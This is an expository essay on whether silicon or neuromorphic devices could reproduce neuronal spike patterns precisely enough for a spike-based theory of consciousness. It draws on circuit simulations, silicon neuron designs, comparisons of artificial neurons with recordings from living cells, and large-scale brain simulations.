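Within nervous tissue, different mechanisms can produce much the same pattern. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm in a lobster's stomach, in which three groups of neurons burst in turn about every 1.5 seconds. Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different amounts of each ion channel, and each synapse could have five or six strengths, from zero to nearly strong enough to fix the receiving cell's voltage. They ran every combination:

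$$5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

How many of these circuits produced "the same" rhythm depends on how strict the comparison is.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measures of the rhythm within the normal range of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 measures within 10% of one chosen medium-speed circuit | 633 | 0.003% |

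A cycle in the normal range could last anywhere from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds, so only the last row describes near-identical rhythms. Similar searches around a fast and a slow circuit found 534 and 207 circuits respectively. Even in these small groups, most of the synapses ranged over all the strengths tested.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulations can show how real nervous systems vary. Grashow, Brookings and Marder therefore tested living cells by connecting single crab neurons to a simulated neuron (*Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, 2010). The crab neurons differed considerably, but the pairs could produce similar rhythms once the experimenters adjusted the strength of the connections and of one membrane current.

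These results suggest that a pattern of firing can stay much the same while the channels and synapses beneath it differ. This helps the spike theorist, who needs a pattern that two people, or one person at different times, could share. But the results don't show that different circuits can produce the same list of spikes. The 15 measures concern when bursts start and stop, and 10 percent of a 1.5-second cycle is 150 milliseconds, a thousand times the tolerance Muniz sets. Polger and Shapiro could also call the differences ordinary variation, because all the simulated neurons drew on the same set of channels and differed only in how much of each they had.

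Circuits with matching rhythms may also respond differently to a disturbance. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer versions would qualify if each also had to work properly when exposed to the chemicals that modulate the real circuit. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes a later test of 100 models with similar output. The models tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their neurons' membranes. A functionalist would say that circuits that respond differently to a disturbance have different organisations, even if their rhythms match.

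None of this bears directly on experience, since a lobster's stomach rhythm presumably doesn't produce any. The simulated circuits existed only as numbers in a cluster of computers, which took several months to run and classify them all. A cycle that lasted 1.5 seconds in the model took however long the processors needed to compute it. Anyone who counts events in software as spikes therefore has to say whether the pattern occurred at all, and whether its timing should be measured in the model's time or in real time.

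### A part that does everything a neuron does

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, thinks Putnam's bet has become less attractive as neuroscientists have learned what neurons do. The more a part has to do, the fewer materials it can be made of. Almost anything heavy will serve as a paperweight, but a contact lens has to be transparent, flexible and permeable to oxygen.

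A neuron does far more than fire. It can release transmitter from a dendrite without a spike in the cell body, and it exchanges signals with the glial cells around it. It also alters its own sensitivity, which Cao counts as an output because it changes how the neuron will respond later. Some of the same chemistry serves both upkeep and signalling. For example, ATP supplies cells with energy, and neurons and glial cells also use it to signal to one another. A replacement that ran on electricity would still have to release ATP and respond to it. It would have to do all these jobs together, in the same space and at the same speed. A part that could do everything a neuron does might therefore have to be very similar to a neuron.

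Cao also considers a brain's colour, which has no function. Even so, a green duplicate of a brain is probably impossible, because no set of green materials is likely to do everything the brain's materials do. A silicon duplicate might be impossible for the same sort of reason.

Cao says her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle, which doesn't claim that a chip could have a brain's organisation. She is more open to artificial versions of narrow abilities, for which fewer of a neuron's properties matter.

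The argument is also weaker against the spike theory than against a functionalism that requires every function to be copied. If only spikes matter, an engineer can ignore ATP except where it affects the timing of spikes, and a chip might calculate that effect without releasing any ATP. An engineer who has to copy every function can't ignore ATP so easily. Cao observes that a very fine-grained functionalism leads towards a theory on which only biological systems have minds, which is close to the narrow reading's starting point.

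### What an exact claim has to specify

A spike theorist has to make at least five choices to decide whether a chip has "the same pattern", and each choice can be wrong in two directions.

| Choice | If too strict | If too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons | Only this person's cells count, so nobody else can share the experience | Any cells count, so small patterns turn up by chance in every brain |
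| Timing tolerance | No experience ever happens twice | A toothache may match an itch |
| Length of the window | Many of the relevant neurons won't have fired yet | One pattern covers several experiences |
| Exact times or average rates | Harmless jitter changes the experience | Differences carried only by timing disappear |
| Causal links | Every possible response counts, as in functionalism | None count, so lamps and scattered neurons qualify |

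Depending on how we make just two of these choices, both chips in a pair, either one or neither could count as having the same pattern. Suppose two chips are built to copy the same eight spikes as before: A at 3, 14 and 31 milliseconds, B at 8, 27 and 49, and C at 15 and 33. One chip, the player, reads the eight times from memory and produces each spike within 0.01 milliseconds of the original time. The other, the network, has three silicon neurons that drive one another as the originals did. Its A fires at 3.4, 14.8 and 30.7 milliseconds, its B at 7.8, 27.3 and 48.9, and its C at 14.6 and 33.2, so its largest error is 0.8 milliseconds.

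| Which chip has the pattern? | No causal links required | Causal links required |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.15 ms | The player only | Neither |
| Tolerance of 1 ms | Both | The network only |

Other criteria would change the table again. If only firing rates matter, the network passes, because each of its neurons fires as often as its counterpart in the original. If the order of spikes matters, the network fails even with a tolerance of 1 millisecond, because C now fires just before A's second spike instead of just after it.

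Experiments on people could help to set how far spike times can shift before the pattern counts as a different one. If shifting certain spikes by 1 millisecond reliably changed what volunteers said they saw, a tolerance of 1 millisecond would be too loose for those neurons. Experiments are much less help in deciding whether the causal links between spikes matter, because the same spikes would produce the same report with or without those links, as in the replay. Theorists therefore have to decide by argument whether a device that replays the spikes could have a toothache.

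## How closely transistors can reproduce neuronal firing

Engineers can measure how closely a chip reproduces a neuron's spikes. Playing back known spike times is easy, because even a cheap digital clock can time pulses to within a millionth of a second. It is much harder to build a circuit that receives a neuron's inputs and fires when the neuron would. The replacement neurons that Muniz and Chalmers imagine have to do this.

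### Three things called spikes

In an analogue silicon neuron, a spike is a voltage pulse. Current charges a capacitor until its voltage reaches a threshold, and transistors then drive the voltage up and back down.

Digital neuromorphic chips represent spikes as messages. According to *Single-transistor-based electronic neurons and synapses*, chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 use accumulators to add up inputs, comparators to check totals, and lookup tables to specify how values change over time. When a total passes a threshold, the chip sends the address of the neuron that fired to the circuits that represent its targets. The resulting stream of messages is very similar to a list of (neuron, time) pairs, except that the time is usually an update step number.

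In an ordinary program, a spike is a change to a number in memory, perhaps from 0 to 1. The processor may update the neurons one after another, so two spikes that are simultaneous in the model happen at different times in the machine.

Suppose neuron A should fire 14 milliseconds after the start. In an analogue circuit that runs at the speed of a brain, the voltage in A's circuit jumps at 14 milliseconds. A digital chip with one-millisecond steps sends a message carrying A's address in step 14. In a slow simulation, A's entry for step 14 might not change to 1 until an hour after the program starts. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2 chip runs about 1,000 times faster than a brain, so its pulse would come after about 14 microseconds.

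USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* contrasts devices that physically embody a neuron's dynamics with silicon chips that "merely simulate neural activity". That description fits digital chips, but analogue silicon neurons also produce real pulses by building up charge. Muniz counts the events in all three kinds of device as spikes.

### Why a transistor can imitate an ion channel

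*A silicon neuron* (Mahowald and Douglas, 1991) described an analogue chip that imitated the ion currents behind a nerve impulse in real time, using little power. The chip could do this with a few transistors because the physics of silicon resembles that of a cell membrane.

Hynna and Boahen (2007), in *Thermodynamically Equivalent Silicon Models of Voltage-Dependent Ion Channels*, explain the resemblance. To open, part of a channel protein has to get over an energy barrier, and the fraction of proteins with enough thermal energy falls exponentially as the barrier rises. The voltage across the membrane raises or lowers the barrier roughly in proportion. The rate at which closed channels open is therefore

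$$\alpha(V) = A\,e^{-b_1 (V - V_H)/RT}$$

where *V* is the membrane voltage, *A* is the rate at a reference voltage $V_H$, $b_1$ says how steeply the barrier changes with voltage, *R* is the gas constant and *T* the temperature. For a channel that opens as the voltage rises, $b_1$ is negative, so the rate grows exponentially.

In a transistor, electrons have to get over a barrier to enter the channel between two terminals, the source and the drain. The voltage on the third terminal, the gate, lowers that barrier. When the gate voltage is too low to switch the transistor fully on, the current is

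$$I = I_0\left(e^{(\kappa V_G - V_S)/U_T} - e^{(\kappa V_G - V_D)/U_T}\right)$$

Here $V_G$, $V_S$ and $V_D$ are the voltages at the gate, source and drain, $I_0$ is a baseline current, and κ, typically about 0.7, describes how well the gate controls the barrier. $U_T$ is a voltage set by temperature, 25.4 millivolts at room temperature. If the drain is more than about 100 millivolts above the source, the second term is negligible, and every extra 84 millivolts on the gate multiplies the current by ten. Digital designers treat a transistor in this state as off and its current as leakage.

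One transistor still can't represent a whole channel. The fraction *u* of channels that are open changes according to

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \alpha(V)(1-u) - \beta(V)\,u$$

where β is the closing rate. Hynna and Boahen used one transistor to set the opening rate, another to set the closing rate, and a capacitor whose voltage represents the logarithm of *u*. The logarithm saves them from having to build a circuit that multiplies. Their complete channel has eight transistors.

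The circuit also corrected a simplification in the 1991 design, which had kept the channels' speed of response fixed. In a living cell, the time that sodium channels take to shut off varies from about 8 milliseconds just below threshold to 1 millisecond at the peak of a spike. Keeping this time fixed changes the height and width of the spike. A wider spike can let more calcium into the cell, which can alter the timing of later spikes in this neuron and others.

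Designers of silicon neurons choose how much biological detail to keep. In *A Bio-Physically Inspired Silicon Neuron*, Farquhar and Hasler (2005) used six transistors and four capacitors to build a neuron with sodium and potassium channels. A more faithful neuron takes up more of the chip, so fewer fit.

### Typical firing and exact firing

The simplest useful model of a neuron leaves out the channels. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which *Conductive Bridge Random Access Memory (CBRAM)* describes as a leaky resistor and a capacitor in parallel, inputs charge the capacitor and the charge slowly leaks away. If *V* is the voltage above rest and *D* the level to which a steady input would eventually raise it, then

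$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -V + D, \qquad V(t) = D\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

The time constant τ says how quickly the neuron responds. When *V* reaches the threshold θ, the neuron fires and *V* returns to zero. The time between spikes is therefore

$$T = \tau \ln \frac{D}{D - \theta}$$

With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a threshold of 15 millivolts and a drive of 30 millivolts, *T* is 20 ln 2, or about 13.9 milliseconds. Suppose an engineer copies this neuron perfectly except that the time constant is 1 percent too long.

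| Spike | Original | Copy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 13.86 ms | 14.00 ms | 0.14 ms |
| 2nd | 27.73 ms | 28.00 ms | 0.28 ms |
| 10th | 138.6 ms | 140.0 ms | 1.4 ms |
| 100th | 1,386 ms | 1,400 ms | 14 ms |

The copy fires 71.4 times a second and the original 72.1, an excellent match by most standards. But the copy's timing error already exceeds Muniz's tolerance of 0.15 milliseconds at the second spike, and by the hundredth spike, the copy is one full spike behind.

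Neurons that barely reach threshold are even harder to copy. If the drive is only 16 millivolts, the neuron first fires after 55.5 milliseconds, and a threshold 1 percent too high delays that spike by 3.3 milliseconds.

Analogue circuits rarely achieve errors as small as 1 percent without careful adjustment. Transistors of the same design on the same chip commonly need gate voltages that differ by a few millivolts to carry the same current. The current through a weakly driven transistor depends exponentially on gate voltage, and the formula gives a change of about 15 percent for a difference of 5 millivolts. This sensitivity makes it hard to copy a particular ion channel, even though the exponential relation makes it easy to imitate the general behaviour of one.

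Digital circuits avoid this mismatch, and two identical digital chips can give exactly the same result. But they simulate time in steps. With one-millisecond steps, the spike due at 13.86 milliseconds would come at 14 and the next at 28, almost the same error as in the table. Shorter steps reduce the error but require more computation.

The steady drive in this example makes the neuron harder to copy, because nothing corrects the copy's timing when it falls behind. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly gave neurons in slices of rat cortex the same input. When the current was constant, the spike times drifted from one repetition to the next. When it fluctuated, the neurons repeated their spikes to within about a millisecond, because a sudden rise in current can make a neuron fire at nearly the same moment even if its starting voltage is slightly off. The right fluctuating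 input can correct a silicon neuron's timing in the same way.

In a network, however, each neuron's inputs come from other neurons, whose firing may also be slightly wrong. Michael London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra spike in a neuron of the rat's cortex leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. A freely running copy of a brain would therefore soon produce a different list of spikes, and so would a second living brain that started in almost the same state. A spike theorist who wants such a copy to share the original's experiences for more than a moment must accept a looser match than Muniz's.

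### What the best copies have achieved

Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, made one of the most careful attempts to copy particular living cells. They recorded from neurons in slices of rat brain, taken from the hippocampus and a region that controls breathing, while injecting currents that mixed sudden steps with irregular fluctuations. An optimisation program used about a second of each recording to find the settings for an analogue circuit whose channels behave like the cell's. They then tested the circuit's predictions on new currents, using 60 patterns of current in all.

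Ordinary transistor circuits make every model ion channel open equally abruptly as the voltage rises, but living channels differ in how abruptly they open. Abu-Hassan and colleagues solved this problem by adding the currents of several simple circuits with different thresholds. Nine such circuits together reproduced the opening curve of one potassium channel very closely.

Their headline result is a match of 94 to 97 percent between predicted and recorded voltages. The score is

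$$1 - \frac{\text{typical difference between the two voltages}}{\text{full range of the voltage}}$$

where the typical difference is the root mean square. This score is lenient about spikes because spikes are so brief. Suppose a cell fires ten times a second, and a model follows its voltage perfectly between spikes but never fires. If each missed spike puts the model wrong by half the range for 1 millisecond, it is wrong for 1 percent of the time. The typical difference is √(0.01 × 0.5²), or 0.05, so a model that never fires would score 95 percent.

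Abu-Hassan and colleagues also report how many spikes coincided, using a measure that is zero for chance agreement and 100 percent for a perfect match.

| What the circuit had to predict | Voltage match | Spike coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal cell, first example | 94% | 29% |
| Hippocampal cell, second example | 95.5% | 43% |
| Respiratory cell, first example | 95% | 71% |
| Respiratory cell, second example | 94% | 56% |
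| A neuron simulated with standard equations | 96.4% | 91% to 97% |

The circuit matched a simulated neuron far better than a living one, probably because living cells have random fluctuations and channels that the circuit lacks. A fair comparison would also include how often each cell's spikes coincided across two trials with the same current.

Abu-Hassan and colleagues solved the circuit's equations on a computer and compared the results with living cells. They also measured the voltage of a chip with three kinds of channel, and the equations predicted its behaviour well. In the comparisons with living cells, they injected current only into the cell body, used drugs to block signals from other neurons, and left out the active properties of the dendrites. They therefore didn't test how the circuit would respond to thousands of synapses.

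Pazos, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic and neural behaviours in a standard silicon transistor*, aimed for simplicity instead. Existing electronic neurons use at least 18 transistors each. Pazos and colleagues made a single transistor fire like a neuron by leaving its body almost disconnected and applying a high voltage, so that fast electrons knocked others loose. Positive charge then built up in the body and let more current through, a runaway process comparable to the opening of sodium channels. A second transistor controls how quickly the charge drains away, so the pair can add up pulses, fire and reset.

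The device took between 10 microseconds and 2 milliseconds to fire, depending on the voltage, and kept working for over 10 million cycles. But Pazos and colleagues compared it with the general behaviour of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron rather than with recordings from cells. The device is a cheap way to build units that fire, but their comparison is not evidence that one transistor can do what a particular neuron does.

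In *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex*, Midya, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used recordings from three areas of the cortex of awake macaques. Their device is a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on its past. Clusters of silver atoms inside it form and break a conducting thread, which produces pulses of current at partly random times. They could make the pulses regular, irregular or grouped in bursts by changing the voltage, temperature and circuit settings.

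Loughborough University's *Transneuron AI chip mimics brain activity* says that the device reproduced the activity of all three areas "with 70-100% accuracy". This doesn't mean that 70 to 100 percent of the spikes matched. Midya and colleagues compared two measures of irregularity, based on the intervals Δ between successive spikes:

$$CV_1 = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta}{\text{mean of } \Delta}, \qquad CV_2 = \text{mean of } \frac{2\,|\Delta_{n+1} - \Delta_n|}{\Delta_{n+1} + \Delta_n}$$

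They plotted each recorded neuron as a point and drew a boundary around all the points the device had produced. The boundary enclosed about 70 percent of the neurons from an area that plans reaching movements, and all the neurons from the other two areas. A neuron could fall inside the boundary even if no device setting had produced quite the same values.

Two very different lists of spike times can have the same irregularity. A neuron with intervals of 10, 30, 10 and 30 milliseconds fires at 10, 40, 50 and 80 milliseconds, while one with intervals of 30, 10, 30 and 10 fires at 30, 40, 70 and 80. Both have a $CV_1$ of 0.5 and a $CV_2$ of 1, and doubling every interval changes neither value. The device matched the irregularity of a neuron's firing, but it couldn't repeat an exact list of spike times on demand because its pulses are partly random.

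Texas A&M Engineering's *New brain cell like nanodevices work together to identify mutations in viruses* (2020) reports a single component that can produce about 15 types of neuronal firing. Copying a type of firing is useful for building efficient computers, but a spike theorist could accept it as enough for consciousness only if experience depended on no finer detail of the firing.

### Electronic neurons among living ones

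Another way to test an artificial neuron is to connect it to living ones. In 2000, Attila Szücs and colleagues built an analogue electronic neuron that fired in bursts like a neuron from the lobster's pyloric circuit. They connected it to living neurons from that circuit through an adjustable electronic link, so that each side influenced the other. The rhythm of the mixed circuit depended on the strength and sign of the link. When the living neurons had lost their normal rhythm, adding the electronic neuron could restore it.

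The electronic neuron both drove the living cells and responded to them, so it did more than play back a recording. It used a few simple equations and did not replicate the cell's ion channels. But the test was whether the circuit produced a regular rhythm, and circuits with very different spikes can do that.

Researchers can also replace part of a neuron. In a technique called dynamic clamp, a computer reads a living cell's voltage, calculates the current that a certain channel would carry at that voltage, and injects it:

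$$I = g(V)\,(E - V)$$

where *g* is how easily ions pass through the channel and *E* is the voltage at which their flow would stop. Unlike the clamps in the replay thought experiment, a dynamic clamp leaves the neuron free to respond.

In a discussion of *Can You Make a Conscious Machine?* on The Brains Blog, Eric Thomson offered dynamic clamp as evidence that digital devices can replace neurons, or at least their essential electrical properties. Matthew Piper replied that such experiments reproduce only some of those properties, and only while the device is connected to living tissue. Thomson agreed that the experiments don't reproduce how the properties are spread across the dendrites, but thought a device could probably reproduce the effects. Piper's objection is partly right. The lobster circuit shows that a separate electronic unit can stand in for a cell, but a unit that works in a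 small rhythmic circuit might fail in the cortex.

Later hybrids have tested fidelity less strictly. The University of Southampton's *New study allows Brain and Artificial Neurons to link up* (2020) describes living and artificial neurons that communicated over the internet through memristors acting as synapses. Internet delays vary by milliseconds, so the link can't preserve timing to a fraction of a millisecond. In 2026, Neuroscience News' *Printable Artificial Neurons That “Talk” to Living Brain Cells* reported that signals from printed devices could reliably trigger activity in living neural circuits. In Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells*, Mark Hersam, one of the researchers, said they were trying to mimic the brain "as faithfully as possible". But living neurons also respond to plain electrical pulses, as visual implants show, so their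 response is weak evidence that a device resembles a neuron.

### The complexity of one cortical neuron

In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much a simple model neuron leaves out. They started with a detailed computer model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, including its branching dendrites and over a thousand synapses. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model cell would fire in response to its inputs.

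A network with a single hidden layer could imitate a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, but the pyramidal cell needed five to eight layers. Most of the difference came from one type of channel, the NMDA receptor, which opens fully only if transmitter has arrived and the voltage around it is already raised. The effect of one input therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model cell, a much shallower network could imitate it.

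One of their most accurate networks used seven layers of 128 units, nearly 900 in total, to reproduce one cell. At that rate, a copy of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex would need about 14 trillion units. But the number depends on the kind of unit. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same model cell using units that remember past inputs over several lengths of time. Their network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, while the earlier one had millions. An engineer who builds dendrites and slow channels directly into a circuit might likewise need fewer parts.

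Both studies imitated a computer model that simplifies the living cell. They show that replacing each cortical neuron with one leaky integrate-and-fire unit, as many large systems do, would change when neurons fire. The deep networks that reproduced the model's firing ran on ordinary chips, so the studies don't rule out reproducing it with transistors.

### From one neuron to whole brains

Neuromorphic systems are now large enough to compare with animal brains. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can run up to 1.15 billion neurons with 128 billion synapses. In August 2025, Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, which has over 2 billion neurons, about 2 percent as many as a human brain, and over 100 billion synapses. The National University of Singapore puts the number of connections in the human brain at about 100 trillion,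 roughly a thousand times as many.

These figures measure only the systems' capacity. To reproduce a particular brain, a system would also need that brain's wiring, and researchers have mapped the complete wiring of only a few small brains, including that of an adult fruit fly.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring diagram into a working model with over 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each neuron was a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same settings, and it excited or inhibited others depending on the transmitter it was thought to release. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons take part in feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions.

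The model succeeded although it left out the shapes of the neurons, direct electrical connections between cells, and chemicals that act over longer distances. Its neurons were also silent until the researchers activated them, unlike a living fly's. The wiring alone evidently explains a good deal about which neurons respond to which. But Shiu and colleagues tested responses and behaviour, not exact spike times, and nobody has a complete record of the spikes in a fly's brain to compare with the model's.

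In 2025, Felix Wang and colleagues at Sandia ran a model of the fly's wiring on 12 Loihi 2 chips. Spikes that had been numbers in a program's memory became messages between circuits. The model ran much faster than on conventional hardware, but the move did not make it any more like a fly.

Simulations of mammalian brains have to fill larger gaps in the evidence.

| System | Size | Where the wiring comes from | What it leaves out |
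|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point and Darwin Monkey | Over 1 billion and over 2 billion neurons | Whatever the user supplies | Most of the biology of a neuron |
| Fruit-fly model of Shiu and colleagues (2024) | Over 125,000 neurons | A map of one fly's brain | Cell shape, differences between cells, spontaneous firing |
| Mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer (2025) | About 9 million neurons | Statistics from many mice | Learning, and chemicals that adjust whole circuits |
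| Digital Brain of Wenlian Lu and colleagues (2024) | Up to 86 billion neurons | Brain scans of a person | Dendrites, and the actual connections between cells |

The mouse simulation, by the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers, divides each neuron into many compartments, so it can represent activity in the dendrites. Each second of activity took about half a minute to compute. The Digital Brain has as many neurons as a person but treats each as a single point. Brain scans show thick bundles of fibres, not individual synapses, so the program has to fill in the detailed wiring. Lu and colleagues found that the simulation matched the slow signals of functional MRI well. But very different lists of spikes could produce those signals, because each point in a scan averages over many thousands of neurons and several seconds.

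Researchers currently have to choose between detail and size. The most exact tests involve single cells with no synaptic input, and the largest simulations don't use the actual wiring of any individual brain. No system has yet used the wiring and inputs of even a small piece of cortex to reproduce its recorded spikes to within a fraction of a millisecond. The best electrode arrays record only some of the neurons in such a piece, so for now nobody could check whether a system had succeeded.

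### Whether energy rules silicon out

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that energy requirements undermine the idea that minds don't depend on what they are made of. He reasons that real information processing uses energy, and that the amount depends on what does the processing. Arguments that consider only abstract patterns ignore this, so they can make uploaded minds and simulated worlds look more feasible than they are.

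A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Hala Point uses up to 2,600 watts for 1.15 billion neurons, so a similar system with the brain's 86 billion would need nearly 200 kilowatts, even though its units are much simpler than real neurons. Abu-Hassan and colleagues' respiratory neuron used 139 billionths of a watt while firing 240 times a second, or 579 trillionths of a joule per spike. At that power, 86 billion of them would need about 12 kilowatts. If the power fell in proportion to the firing rate, they would need about 250 watts at five spikes a second. Neither figure includes the synapses, which would probably use more power than the neurons.

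A functionalist can reply that these figures show only that a silicon brain would use a lot of energy. A mechanical calculator and an electronic one use different amounts of energy to get the same sum. Thagard's argument is stronger when energy use affects the firing itself. Circuits that waste power give off heat, so engineers have to spread them out or slow them down, and either change can delay signals. Inside a living brain, the heat could also damage tissue. These are reasons to expect some designs to fail, but 12 kilowatts is not much for a building full of computers. Thagard's argument therefore counts much more against the claim that any material would work in practice than against silicon.

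Ulhaq (2024), in *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness*, is optimistic that combining neuromorphic hardware with brain simulations could help create artificial consciousness. The engineering partly supports this view, since transistors can already reproduce many types of neuronal firing and some of the spikes of particular cells, and nothing known about silicon prevents closer copies. But a closer match would be evidence of consciousness only to someone who already thinks that the firing is enough to produce it.
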